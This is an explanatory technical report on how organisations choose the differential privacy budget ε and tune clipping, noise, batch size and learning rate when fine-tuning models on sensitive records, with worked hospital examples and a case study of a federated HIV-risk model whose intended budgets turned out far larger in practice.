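The simplest way to choose ε is to copy it from an organisation that seems comparable, but the same value can give very different protection depending on how much of a user's data it covers. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, compares several public releases. Google's Community Mobility Reports protect what a user contributes in one day, while LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API protects a month of contributions. Facebook's URL dataset protects a single action, such as one user viewing one post.

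Facebook's researchers chose the noise so that 99% of users would get a stated guarantee across all their actions, with weaker protection for the most active 1%. If a bank copied only the ε for a single action and applied it to single transactions, without working out the guarantee for each customer, its busiest customers might have almost no formal protection.

Published values can also change while the deployments stay the same. Several ε values on Desfontaines's list fell when he began using a tighter conversion formula. An entry in the registry also does not mean that anyone has approved the chosen ε. Under the plan Howarth presented, an editorial board would check whether entries are complete but not judge the quality of the deployment.

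The US census's use of differential privacy, one of the best-known precedents, has also lost official support. In early June 2026 the US Department of Commerce banned "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, according to Desfontaines in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*. The ban does not cover models trained by hospitals or banks, but an organisation that cites the 2020 census as a precedent will now have to explain why the same department has rejected the method.

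### Setting a ceiling

An organisation can instead set one ceiling or default for all its projects. Desfontaines recommends this in his thesis, based on experience of introducing differential privacy at a large technology company. He argues that looking for a perfect ε wastes resources, and that a default of a reasonable order of magnitude lets most projects go ahead without a long discussion.

If a project cannot meet the default ε, its data may be too detailed to anonymise at all, in which case a slightly larger ε won't help. The project team may also be asking for more detail than it needs, such as statistics for every minute when hourly ones would do. The thesis suggests negotiating over ε only if a small increase would make the project feasible, taking into account how sensitive the data are, who will see the results and how long the organisation will keep them.

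A default privacy budget saves the most effort where an organisation makes many routine releases. A hospital fine-tuning its first language model has no routine releases to apply it to, and somebody there still has to choose the default. If a single ceiling applies regardless of dataset size, a small clinic would also lose far more accuracy than a large hospital by meeting it.

Ay and colleagues write that there is no consensus on acceptable values of ε, but that biomedical research often aims for 2 or less, while consumer applications may tolerate 5 to 10. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*. In their abstract, they call ε of about 10 "moderate" and about 1 "strict", but they later describe the range from 5 to 10 as "strong" protection.

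A hospital that trained a model at ε = 8 could thus cite one 2026 review to claim that its protection was strong, and another to show that its ε was four times the usual biomedical target. Neither judgement follows from the mathematics, and the disagreement is hard to resolve from the studies. Mohammadi and colleagues found that many leave out δ or state it inconsistently, and some omit the final budget or the accounting method.

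### Working back from attack risk or from accuracy

An organisation can also use the bounds on an attacker's success to calculate ε from a concrete level of risk that an ethics committee can discuss. Suppose a hospital decides that an attacker who starts with a 10% suspicion must never get above 50%. The attacker's odds may then rise from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9, so ε can be at most ln 9, or about 2.2.

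But the answer depends heavily on the attacker's starting suspicion. If that is 1%, the same 50% limit allows an ε of about 4.6. A journalist who saw Anna enter the hospital would have a much higher starting suspicion than a stranger with a list of names, and the committee has to decide which of them to plan for. Planning for every possible attacker would require a very small ε and probably produce a poor model.

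Some organisations run attacks to help choose their privacy parameters. According to Desfontaines, the US Census Bureau used an attack to inform its decision to adopt differential privacy and the parameters it used in production. LinkedIn reports doing the same to set the parameters for its Single Post Analytics product. An attack gives a more realistic picture of the risk than a worst-case analysis, but designing a good one usually takes expert help, and if it fails, a better attack could still succeed.

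Many projects first decide how accurate the results must be, then look for a privacy budget that allows it. Desfontaines gives an invented example in which a team wants to publish a model that predicts the length of hospital stays. The model reaches acceptable accuracy only at ε = 42. Better privacy accounting lowers this to 21 without changing the model. Closer analysis then shows that the guarantee is ε = 7 for a single visit and ε = 2 for a single diagnosis. Since 75% of the patients have only one visit, most patients have a guarantee of ε = 7, although the guarantee that covers everyone is still ε = 21.

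The team has learned something useful about who bears the risk, but it has not shown that the risk is acceptable, because it fixed the accuracy first and accepted whatever privacy was left. Under this approach, a badly designed model would appear to justify a larger budget than a good one, because it needs more budget to reach the same accuracy. Testing many settings on the private records can also leak information. Desfontaines's thesis suggests counting automatic searches for settings towards the budget but not manual experiments, and calls this a compromise.

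Desfontaines would still often accept a large ε, because organisations that reject one rarely keep their data to themselves and usually turn to k-anonymity or a similar method, which offers no comparable bound. He quotes John Abowd, the Census Bureau's former chief scientist, who says that the first step is to go from infinite to bounded privacy loss and that lowering it comes later. This argument is persuasive when the data will be released anyway, but less so for a hospital that could restrict a model to its own staff or decide not to fine-tune one.

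### The case that ε is not the real problem

Each way of choosing ε has obvious faults, but Cyffers argues that it is wrong and harmful to conclude that differential privacy is therefore unready for general use. In Cyffers's view, privacy risk is hard to measure with any method, even when there is no ε to make the difficulty obvious.

Part of the argument is that people have poor intuitions about privacy. Netflix released what it believed were anonymous viewing records, and researchers linked some of them to named profiles on a public film site. Their chance of success depended on how many films a person had rated, so some people were at more risk than others. People also judge a disclosure by its setting. Someone who published personal details in a patent may still feel that their privacy is violated when a language model uses those details in targeted advertising. No single number can capture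 all of this, and many people struggle with probabilities. Cyffers cites evidence that many don't recognise that 1/10 equals 10/100.

The paper compares ε with accuracy. Most users could not say how accurate a classifier must be for a given job, because that depends on how common each class is and how serious each kind of mistake is. Experts work out the required accuracy, and nobody proposes abandoning accuracy as a measure. Cyffers thinks ε should be treated the same way, especially since it keeps its meaning under repeated use and further processing, unlike many rival measures.

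Cyffers also claims that the scope of the budget matters more than its exact value. Suppose 100 hospitals train a model together and each adds noise to its own updates. If nobody trusts the central server, the budget for each hospital's messages might be ε = 10. If everyone trusts the server and the guarantee covers only the combined result, the same noise gives an ε of about 10/√100 = 1. The second figure looks ten times better, although the hospitals add the same noise and send the same messages in both cases.

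Another way to get a small ε is to use label differential privacy, which protects only the value the model is learning to predict. For example, a model might predict a severe disease from other health data, with only the diagnosis protected. Cyffers points out that if the predictions are good, the unprotected health data must reveal a lot about the diagnosis. Cyffers would worry more about such a model with a small ε than about one that protects the whole record with a larger ε. Researchers who treat a low ε as the goal have an incentive to protect less of each record.

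The third claim is that newcomers who hear that nobody knows how to set ε may choose a method that seems easier to explain, such as a score for how closely synthetic records resemble real ones. Cyffers calls the advantages of such methods non-existent because they do not protect the data. The paper also mentions InstaHide, a method for disguising training data whose supporters kept promoting it after researchers had shown that they could reconstruct the data in full. Privacy researchers have little reason to break one weak method after another, so Cyffers would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims privacy without a differential privacy guarantee.

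When careful accounting produces a very large ε, the paper recommends first checking whether the calculation is tight, then changing the algorithm. If the budget remains large, either the techniques aren't good enough yet or the task is incompatible with privacy. Its example of an incompatible task is an advertising model that learns to predict the clicks it is supposed to keep private. However, differential privacy permits a model to learn general patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer, and apply them to individuals. An accurate prediction about a customer therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has leaked that customer's record.

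### Apple's daily budget

Cyffers uses Apple's first deployment of differential privacy to show that a small advertised privacy budget can be misleading. Apple advertised a budget (ε) of 1, but its system allowed 16 per day. A budget of 16 lets one person's data change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 8.9 million, compared with 2.7 for a budget of 1. The budget reset every day, so the total kept growing and, by simple addition, reached 112 after a week.

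An organisation can renew a budget without deceiving anyone. Desfontaines's thesis explains that an organisation that publishes new data indefinitely has to attach its guarantee to a period of time, as Google and LinkedIn do. It can then no longer state a limit on a person's total privacy loss. In Apple's case, someone who knew only the advertised figure could not have worked out how much privacy a user lost in a day, let alone in a year. Choosing better between 1 and 2 would not have fixed this, which supports Cyffers's view that scope comes first.

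### Scope also takes expertise

The difficulty of choosing ε is a weak reason to replace differential privacy with k-anonymity. The value of k is no easier to justify, and Desfontaines argues in his thesis that ε has a clearer meaning. Organisations still need expertise, but much of it is needed to decide what ε covers rather than to choose its value.

A hospital might fine-tune its model every three months at ε = 2, using mostly the same patients. By simple addition, a patient who stays in the data has a total ε of 8 after one year and 40 after five. The hospital could still print "ε = 2" on its information leaflet, although that figure covers only one round of fine-tuning. Noticing the problem takes knowledge that may be split between a data manager, who knows how often the model is retrained and how long patients stay in the records, and a privacy researcher, who knows how privacy losses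 add up.

Composition is also unlike most of what security staff already know. According to the thesis, two encrypted files stay encrypted when combined, but two anonymised releases are less anonymised together than either is alone. It also describes honest mistakes as much more likely than deliberate attacks, and concludes that good software won't help enough without training.

The precise value of ε also matters more than Cyffers suggests. The paper says that only the order of magnitude is crucial, but ε is an exponent, so values within one order of magnitude can give very different protection. A 10% suspicion can rise to at most 23% at ε = 1, but to 99.96% at ε = 10. Most of the disagreement between the medical reviews lies within that range. A hospital concerned with the worst case therefore cannot treat ε = 2 and ε = 10 as roughly the same.

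Some of this disagreement is about values, so more technical knowledge won't settle it. Cynthia Dwork, who helped invent differential privacy, told Harvard SEAS that the choice to implement it is always a policy decision, not a technical one, yet general audiences always ask first how to choose ε. A specialist can explain to a hospital the privacy risk that ε = 4 permits, but the hospital must decide whether its patients should bear it.

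### Why loose budgets still stop known attacks

The main reason to be relaxed about the exact value of ε is that real attacks are usually far less successful than the bounds allow. Desfontaines writes that differential privacy gives surprisingly good protection in practice even at large ε, and that researchers don't fully understand why. Cyffers offers a partial explanation for large models. With so many possible outputs, an attacker will struggle to find the ones that reveal the most, and reconstructing a whole dataset seems infeasible as long as ε is small relative to the number of dimensions.

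In *JUMP*, researchers fine-tuned LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that fills in masked words, on 1,000 scientific papers. They then tried to distinguish those papers from 1,000 others, with access to the model from before fine-tuning. This attack stayed near chance from ε = 1 to ε = 20. The experiments also included a budget of 0.01 and a much smaller adapter trained without noise.

| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | Attack AUC (0.5 is guessing) | Members found when 1% of non-members are wrongly flagged |
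|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1,024, no privacy | 4.66 | 0.675 | 6.6% |
| Same adapter, ε = 20 | 7.05 | 0.520 | 1.4% |
| Same adapter, ε = 10 | 7.89 | 0.514 | 1.3% |
| Same adapter, ε = 1 | 18.67 | 0.502 | 1.2% |
| Same adapter, ε = 0.01 | 55.77 | 0.529 | 1.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16, no privacy | 5.22 | 0.512 | 0.7% |

A version of the attack that could query only the fine-tuned model did no better than chance at any of the four budgets. Cutting ε from 20 to 0.01 made perplexity about eight times worse but gave no measurable protection against either version.

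The differences between the private models are too small to support a ranking. The highest AUC among them, 0.529, came from the strictest budget, where the formal guarantee should keep the expected AUC below about 0.503. With 1,000 papers in each group, chance alone could account for most of the gap. A slight difference between the two sets of papers, or the study's approximate privacy accounting, may also have contributed.

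The last row of the table weakens the case for relying on attack results. A much smaller adapter, trained without noise, resisted the attack about as well as the private models and had lower perplexity than all of them. A hospital that judged privacy only by this test would choose the small adapter and have no privacy guarantee. *LoRA-Leak* and *LoRA and Privacy* both found cases in which LoRA without noise leaks far more, so the small adapter's result may not hold for other data or other attacks.

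A successful attack gives a lower bound on how much a model leaks, and the accountant's ε gives an upper bound. For a model trained at ε = 20, these bounds are very far apart, and researchers cannot yet tell where between them the true risk lies. The *JUMP* results also come from only one kind of text and one language model, and an average over 1,000 papers could hide a few that are easy to identify.

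If someone finds a better attack, an organisation using differential privacy can lower ε until the formal guarantee becomes meaningful again. Desfontaines contrasts this with k-anonymity, where raising k from 20 to 30 will not stop an attack that subtracts one total from another. For a model, lowering ε means retraining with more noise, which protects patients only if the hospital can withdraw the old version. Once outsiders have a copy of the model's parameters, its original ε is the only formal protection those patients will have.

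## How clipping, noise, batch size and learning rate are tuned

After an organisation has chosen ε, δ and the unit of privacy, someone still has to set the clipping bound, the batch size, the number of passes over the data and the learning rate. These settings can determine whether the private model is useful, but they don't weaken the guarantee if the budget is fixed. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues wrote that the tricks for choosing them were scattered among papers or "stored in the heads of practitioners". They tried to write the tricks down in a guide, and later work has corrected parts of it.

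### Too much clipping and too little

Suppose the gradients from a hospital's ordinary admission notes have a length of about 1, while those from notes on a rare disease, which the model predicts badly, have a length of 10. A clipping bound C of 1 leaves the ordinary gradients unchanged but shrinks the rare-disease gradients to a tenth of their length, which most reduces what the model learns from the patients it predicts worst. Raising C to 10 leaves all the gradients unchanged, but makes the standard deviation of the noise, σC, ten times larger.

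Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, express this trade-off as the expected squared error in the summed gradient of one batch:

error(C) = C²σ²d + ‖ Σ (1 − C/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ ‖²

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, and the sum runs over the gradients longer than C. The term C²σ²d comes from the noise and grows with the square of C. The rest is the bias from clipping, which disappears once C exceeds the longest gradient.

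The right clipping bound C also depends on the learning rate. When every gradient is longer than C, halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves each DP-SGD update unchanged, because the clipped gradients and the noise both halve. Ponomareva and colleagues show results for an image classifier whose accuracy stays about the same as long as the product of C and the learning rate does. Someone who compares clipping bounds at a single learning rate may therefore reject a good bound only because the steps were too short. Once C is larger than the gradients' lengths, raising it further only adds noise, and accuracy collapses.

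### Why settings from ordinary training fail

Without differential privacy, an engineer can set the clipping bound as high as they like because no noise is scaled to it. They can usually keep Adam's default learning rate and train until the model stops improving.

Developers training a model with differential privacy have to fix the number of passes over the data before they set the noise, because the noise depends on it. They may stop early, but every step beyond the plan would exceed the privacy budget. A learning rate that would merely slow ordinary training can leave a private model undertrained at the end of its planned steps, so Ponomareva and colleagues recommend retuning the learning rate even with Adam.

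Private training also favours much larger batches, because they spread the added noise over more records. If the number of updates stays the same, the benefit levels off at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of updates. For the hospital with 50,000 records, ε = 2.4 and 500 updates, that is about 3,500 records per batch. Training would then take 35 passes over the data instead of ten.

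The size of the LoRA adapter may also need to change with the privacy budget. When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned a small image model to recognise types of scene, raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 16 lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 38.0% at ε = 0.5, but only from 65.1% to 64.8% at ε = 8.

### What the 2023 recipe got wrong about clipping

For an organisation with a fixed ε and limited computing power, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend starting with the largest batch and the most passes over the data that its computing power allows, and finding a good learning rate without privacy. The engineer then turns on clipping with the noise still at zero, tries values of the clipping norm C such as 0.1, 1 and 10, and keeps the smallest that harms the model only slightly. Finally, the engineer computes the noise multiplier σ from the privacy budget and searches for the learning rate again with noise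 on.

Rehn and colleagues tested whether the same clipping bound and batch size suit different problems. Their main models were two image classifiers, ViT-Tiny with about 5 million parameters and ViT-Base with about 85 million. The image datasets were SUN397 (87,000 photographs of 397 kinds of scene), Cassava (6,000 photographs of plant diseases) and CIFAR-100 (50,000 images in 100 classes). They also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 18,000 newsgroup posts. For ViT-Tiny on SUN397, they tried all 640 combinations of ten batch sizes, eight clipping bounds and eight learning rates.

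In experiments on SUN397, the best clipping bound C was larger when privacy was stronger (smaller ε), whereas earlier theory implied that it should be smaller. The best C was also larger for ViT-Tiny than for the more capable ViT-Base.

The error formula helps explain why. In the simplest case, where all B gradients in a batch have the same direction and the same length L, the best bound (the one with the least error) is L/(1 + σ²d/B²). For a LoRA adapter with 500,000 parameters and batches of 1,000, this is two thirds of L at σ = 1 and one third at σ = 2. More noise therefore lowers the best bound if L stays the same. But noise also slows learning, so the model keeps predicting more records badly and their gradients stay long. If L more than doubles when σ doubles in this example, the best bound goes up. Rehn and colleagues measured gradient lengths during training and found that they increased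 as ε fell.

This undermines two shortcuts in the 2023 guide. The first is to search for the clipping bound C with zero noise, which does not account for how much harder noise makes the task and so may give a bound that is too small for a strict privacy budget. The second is to tune a small model and reuse most of its settings on a large one, but the smaller model here needed a larger C.

The Choice of clipping bound, C, affects accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Rehn and colleagues compared a tuned bound with automatic clipping, a 2023 method that removes the need to choose C by scaling every gradient to about the same length. In effect, it uses a very small bound. The figures are for ViT-Tiny, with accuracy averaged over classes.

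| Dataset | ε | Automatic clipping | Tuned bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 0.5 | 40.3% | 43.0% |
| SUN397 | 8 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| Cassava | 0.5 | 60.4% | 63.7% |
| Cassava | 8 | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5 | 78.1% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 84.6% | 84.7% |

Under strict privacy, small clipping bounds did the most harm to the classes that were already hardest for the model. A hospital that looks only at overall accuracy could miss this. On the newsgroup posts, the choice of bound made little difference. The link between task difficulty and C may hold only for methods such as LoRA, which train a small share of a model's parameters. When the researchers trained all the parameters, very large bounds worked best for both easy and hard tasks.

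### A rule for batch size

Much of the earlier advice in favour of large batches assumed a fixed number of updates. An organisation with limited computing power is more likely to fix the number of passes over the data, in which case doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. The usual method is to choose the batch size at which noise per update stops falling. Rehn and colleagues show that this method fails when the number of passes is fixed, because the noise keeps falling until the batch contains the whole dataset. That leaves one update per pass and gives poor accuracy.

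One way to choose the batch size is to look at the noise that builds up over the whole run, σ√T, where σ is the noise per update and T is the number of updates. The rule is to use the smallest batch size that keeps this total close to its minimum, because it allows the most updates. The run also needs a minimum number of updates, which was about 20 on CIFAR-100 and differs between datasets.

The Gaussian accountant's formula gives approximate totals for the hospital with 50,000 records and ten passes:

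| Batch size | Updates | Total noise at ε = 2.4 | Total noise at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2,000 | 31 | 77 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 22 | 72 |
| 4,000 | 125 | 19 | 71 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 17 | 70 |

At ε = 2.4, the rule suggests batches of a few thousand. At ε = 0.5, batches of 250 keep the total within about 10% of its minimum and allow 16 times as many updates as batches of 4,000. A hospital that tightens its privacy budget without adding passes over the data should therefore consider smaller batches, even though the noise in each update would suggest larger ones.

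### Each trial on private data has a cost

Rehn and colleagues could run hundreds of trials because their datasets are public. With patient records, the chosen settings can reveal information about the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show this with a simple classifier trained on 40 artificial data points. Without outliers, raising one of the classifier's settings only reduced accuracy. After they added eight outliers, the setting's best value was about 8. Anyone who saw the chosen value could therefore tell whether the data included the outliers.

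They built this example to make the leak visible, and a learning rate will usually reveal much less. But the example shows that the common practice of tuning without privacy and then training once with privacy can leak information about the data through the chosen settings. The zero-noise search for the clipping norm C has the same flaw if a hospital runs it on its own records.

One way to keep tuning private is to make every trial differentially private and add up the budgets. Twenty trials at ε = 1 then give a total of ε = 20, and Papernot and Steinke show that for a fixed number of trials, no smaller total is correct in some cases. They instead draw the number of trials at random, pick the settings for each trial at random, and release only the best model, so an observer doesn't know how many trials it was chosen from. If each trial satisfies ε with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 2ε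 when the number of trials follows a logarithmic distribution. It satisfies 3ε when the number follows a geometric distribution, which Liu and Talwar had proved in 2019. Neither total depends on the average number of trials.

DP-SGD has a δ above 0, so these exact multiples do not apply to it. Its total privacy loss grows slowly, with the logarithm of the average number of trials, but Papernot and Steinke warn that it may still double or triple.

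The random number of trials can also be too low. With a logarithmic distribution that averages ten trials, there is a 27% chance of getting only one. A Poisson distribution stays closer to its average, and it gave the best results for a given privacy budget in a test that tuned the learning rate of a model that reads handwritten digits. The privacy proof also assumes that nobody uses the result of one trial to choose the next. Engineers often do this when they tune, for example by lowering the learning rate after a poor result, and they then have to add up the privacy budgets of all the trials instead.

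*Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling* (Koskela and Kulkarni, 2023) proposes running the tuning trials on a random subset of the private records and extrapolating the best settings to the full dataset. In the paper's experiments, this consistently gave a better balance of privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method, with less computation.

| Where the trials run | Total privacy cost | Main condition or weakness |
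|---|---|---|
| Public data | Only the final run's ε | The public data must be about as hard to learn as the private data |
| Private data, fixed number of trials | The sum over all trials | Every trial needs its own noise |
| Private data, random number of trials | 2ε or 3ε if δ = 0 | Random settings, and only the best model released |
| Random subset of the private data | Lower than for random trials on all the data, in tests | The settings must extrapolate to the full dataset |
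| Private data without noise | No limit | The final run's ε does not cover the choice of settings |

If the hospital has public data that resembles its own, it can tune the clipping bound C on that data without using any of its privacy budget. But the best C depends on how hard the task is, so a bound tuned on easy public text may be too small for difficult clinical notes.

Tuning on private records has to improve the model a lot to justify the privacy budget it uses. In the comparison by Rehn and colleagues, automatic clipping always beat a tuned clipping bound with half the ε. On SUN397, automatic clipping reached 51.0% at ε = 1, against 43.0% for the tuned bound at ε = 0.5. If searching for the clipping bound C would double the total ε, a hospital would probably do better with automatic clipping. It would still need a learning rate and a batch size, which the researchers tuned for both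 methods.

### Adaptive clipping without a search

Adaptive clipping changes the clipping threshold C during training, usually because gradients shrink as the model improves. Most versions add settings, such as how fast C should fall, and tuning these also uses privacy budget. *DP-LAC* (Mehmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this. It is designed for federated learning and protects each participant's whole contribution.

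In the first round, each participant tests several clipping bounds on its own data and reports which one worked best. The server adds noise to the vote counts and starts with the most popular bound. After each round, it measures the model's loss on a public validation set. If the loss has fallen by 5%, the server lowers the clipping bound C by 5% too.

The researchers fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with about 1 billion parameters, across 1,000 simulated participants. The tasks used film reviews (SST-2), sentence pairs (MNLI), and questions paired with passages that may or may not answer them (QNLI). To account for tuning, they gave the competing methods only a third of the privacy budget for the final training. DP-LAC did not need this tuning, so it kept the full budget.

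| Task | ε | Fixed bound, untuned, full budget | Fixed bound, tuned, a third of the budget | Best tuned competitor | DP-LAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 55.8% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 67.7% |
| SST-2 | 4 | 63.9% | 66.8% | 68.8% | 78.1% |
| SST-2 | 8 | 84.6% | 83.0% | 83.5% | 86.4% |
| QNLI | 2 | 54.0% | 56.4% | 57.1% | 59.1% |
| QNLI | 4 | 57.4% | 60.3% | 61.3% | 62.5% |
| QNLI | 8 | 67.7% | 67.7% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
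| MNLI | 4 | 37.2% | 35.3% | 43.2% | 46.3% |

Mehmood and colleagues report an average relative gain of 6.6% over the best competitor, or about 4 percentage points. Most of this gain comes from SST-2 at the two stricter privacy budgets. All of these models are much less accurate than those from federated training without privacy, which reached 92.3% on SST-2, 83.2% on QNLI and 76.6% on MNLI.

With a fixed clipping bound, using two thirds of the privacy budget for tuning raised accuracy in four of the seven cases, made no difference in one and lowered it in two. Tuning an older adaptive method, which sets the bound C from a chosen percentile of the gradient lengths, lowered its accuracy on SST-2 at ε = 8 from 82.7% to 61.5%. The researchers suggest that it did badly because its search did not include the starting bound. The two-thirds share is an approximation based on the 3ε result, which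 requires δ = 0 and a random number of trials, whereas the researchers used δ = 0.00001 and searched a fixed grid.

The private estimate of the starting clipping bound was the weaker part of DP-LAC. In five of the seven cases, the method did better when it started at C = 8 instead. A search without privacy found starting bounds that raised accuracy by a further 2 to 9 points in the five cases tested, so a better choice of C could still improve results substantially.

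Someone using DP-LAC must still choose the learning rate, the LoRA rank, the number of rounds and the list of candidate bounds, and needs a public validation set. The experiments used each benchmark's own validation data, which probably resembles the training data more closely than anything a group of hospitals could publish. A variant without public data uses a third of the budget to measure the participants' losses, and it beat the best tuned competitor in only three of the seven cases.

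### Automating clipping and noise together

*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* describes RLDP, a controller that adjusts clipping and noise during training. At regular intervals, it receives statistics such as the loss, the spread of gradient lengths and the privacy budget used so far. It then sets a separate clipping bound for each LoRA adapter and one noise multiplier for all of them. Its reward is higher when perplexity falls more per unit of ε used.

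The researchers tested RLDP on records of 101,766 hospital stays by patients with diabetes, converted into sentences with a template. On GPT-2, RLDP lowered perplexity by 8% to 30% compared with the best of seven other private methods. The largest gain was at ε = 0.5, where perplexity fell from 2.14 to 1.49. On three larger models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the gains were only about 1% to 3%. Template sentences are easy to predict, which leaves a capable model little room to improve, so real clinical notes might give a different result. RLDP also matched the best competitor's final perplexity in less than a third of the steps, on average.

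RLDP replaces two settings with several others. Its users still have to choose ε, δ, the learning rate, the batch size, the LoRA rank and the number of passes, and they also have to choose how often the controller acts and how it learns from past steps. The researchers report that all 96 combinations of controller settings they tried beat the other methods, so a hospital might do reasonably well by guessing those settings. A more serious problem is that the controller uses gradients and losses before noise is added, and the privacy accountant doesn't count this use. The reported ε therefore leaves out whatever the controller's choices reveal about the records.

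### How much is now written down

A newcomer can now look up much of what only practitioners knew in 2023, though mostly which way to adjust a setting rather than what value to use. Rehn and colleagues advise raising the clipping bound C and using smaller batches as ε falls, and trying a larger C for harder data or a weaker model. They also advise avoiding large batches when training makes few passes over the data, and tuning C, batch size and learning rate together.

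The published values still conflict. Some papers cited by Rehn and colleagues fix C at 0.1 for every experiment, while others fix it at 1. One paper recommends a batch size of about √N, which would be 224 records for the hospital. Others report gains from increasing the batch size up to a million, and some say it hardly needs tuning. Several of these recommendations may be right for the privacy budget, model and amount of computation used in their experiments. To use them, a hospital needs someone who can tell which experiments resemble its own project and predict how hard its task will become once noise is added.

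## Where implementations go wrong, and the tools and standards meant to help

An organisation can aim for a strict ε, use well-known software and still train a model with almost no formal privacy guarantee. *HIV-PrivFed* (Rahman, Adarbah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates a man's risk of having HIV so that clinics can decide whom to test first. The researchers used four noise settings that a conventional rule links to ε values of about 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the actual values they calculated were 22.1, 47.2, 92.9 and 224.1.

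The data came from Sialon-II, a survey of men who have sex with men in 13 European cities in 2013 and 2014. It had 4,716 participants with a valid laboratory result, of whom 497 were HIV-positive. The experiment treated each city as a separate site in federated learning and reserved half of the men for testing. The training half excluded 931 HIV-negative men to make the HIV-positive and HIV-negative groups less unequal. That left 1,427 men, from 59 in Bucharest to 127 in Brighton. Membership alone is sensitive, because anyone who could tell that a man was in the dataset would learn that he has sex with men.

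### How a target of 1 became 22

A noise multiplier of σ = 2 was supposed to give an ε of about 1, and at a large institution it would. For the hospital with 50,000 records in the earlier example, the Gaussian accountant's formula gives an ε of 0.9 at σ = 2, 1.8 at σ = 1.2 and 3.7 at σ = 0.8. These are close to the intended 1, 2 and 4. In Bucharest, the same formula gives a very different result:

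1. The researchers set a batch size of 32. With 59 men, the software split each pass into two steps, so each man had a 50% chance of entering any given step (q = 0.5). At the hospital, q is 0.02.
2. Each city made three passes over its data in each of 30 rounds. For Bucharest, these 90 passes took T = 180 steps.
3. At σ = 2, the formula gives μ = 0.5 × √(180 × (e^(1/4) − 1)), or about 3.6.
4. At δ = 0.00001, this converts to an ε of about 21.

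Rahman and colleagues calculated an ε of 22.1 with an RDP accountant and 20.6 with a PRV accountant. The two results were close, so the software was working correctly. The rule for inferring ε from σ failed because it left out the site's size and the length of training. At ε = 22.1, one man's record can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 4 billion.

Bucharest, the smallest site, has the weakest guarantee for the same reason as the small clinic that copied the hospital's noise multiplier. Most of the other cities had q = 0.25, and with the same noise their ε was 14.6. Each man's record affects only his own city's updates, so his guarantee is his city's ε, and a single guarantee for everyone must use the largest ε of the 13 cities. The 127 men in Brighton add no protection for a man in Bucharest, because the analysis assumes the server may inspect each city's updates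 separately.

The researchers also calculated how the budget would change under other conditions. All these figures are for σ = 0.8, which was meant to give an ε of 4.

| Change | Worst-site ε |
|---|---|
| None (Bucharest, 59 men) | 92.9 |
| Same 1,427 men spread evenly over 13 sites | 66.1 |
| Same men merged into two groups of cities | 25.5 |
| A single site with 1,000 men | 20.4 |
| A single site with 10,000 men | 5.2 |
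| One pass per round instead of three | 44.7 |
| δ raised from 0.00001 to 0.0007 | 81.1 |

A specialist would probably have noticed the effect of the extra passes. Making one pass per round instead of three halved ε to 44.7, while the model's AUROC fell only from 0.648 to 0.642, a drop smaller than the variation between training runs. (AUROC, called AUC in earlier sections, here measures how well the model distinguishes HIV-positive from HIV-negative men.) But an ε of 44.7 is still far too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee, and changing the settings could not have fixed the shortage of men in Bucharest's data.

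### What it cost to meet the targets

Rahman and colleagues then worked out how much noise Bucharest would need to meet the original targets, and trained the model again.

| Noise multiplier σ | Intended ε | Achieved ε in Bucharest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 224.1 | 0.650 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 92.9 | 0.650 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 47.2 | 0.647 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 22.1 | 0.629 |
| 4.4 | 8 | 8.0 | 0.553 |
| 7.9 | 4 | 4.0 | 0.524 |
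| 14.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.515 |
| 27.3 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.523 |

Without differential privacy, the federated model reached 0.628, and models that each city trained alone averaged 0.565. At ε = 8, the cities would therefore have gained nothing measurable by working together. The results also became erratic, with five training runs that differed only in their random numbers finding between 12% and 73% of the HIV-positive men at ε = 8, and between 8% and 92% at ε = 4. A clinic that trained the model once would have no good way of knowing whether it had one of the better or worse runs.

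The upper half of the table could easily mislead a reader who saw only the intended ε into thinking that a model with ε = 2 was slightly more accurate than one without privacy. Rahman and colleagues attribute this advantage to clipping, which seems to have helped the model learn. They found that the noise had no measurable effect until σ reached 2.

An earlier version of the study made the opposite mistake and overstated how much privacy hurt performance. Its private models did little better than chance at every noise level, which it attributed to an inherent problem of small sites. But a run with clipping and no noise did just as badly, with an AUROC of 0.534, so the noise could not have been the cause. With a learning rate of 0.005 and a clipping bound of 1, each step could move the model's parameters by only about 0.005. They could move by at most 0.9 over Bucharest's 180 steps, and the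 model barely changed from its random starting point. Raising the learning rate to 0.2 increased the AUROC at σ = 0.8 to 0.650 without changing the calculated ε.

These results come from one survey and a hard task. Even the best ordinary model, trained on all the cities' data together, reached only 0.696. The same noise might do less harm on a task with a clearer signal. But ε does not depend on the task, so any group of small clinics that trained with these settings would get the same budgets.

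### Errors that the accountant cannot detect

The accountant has no access to the rest of the code, so it cannot detect other calculations that use the records. Rahman and colleagues list several in their own system, including the average of each survey answer, the cut-off for calling a man high-risk and the choice of learning rate. They therefore call even their corrected ε values nominal.

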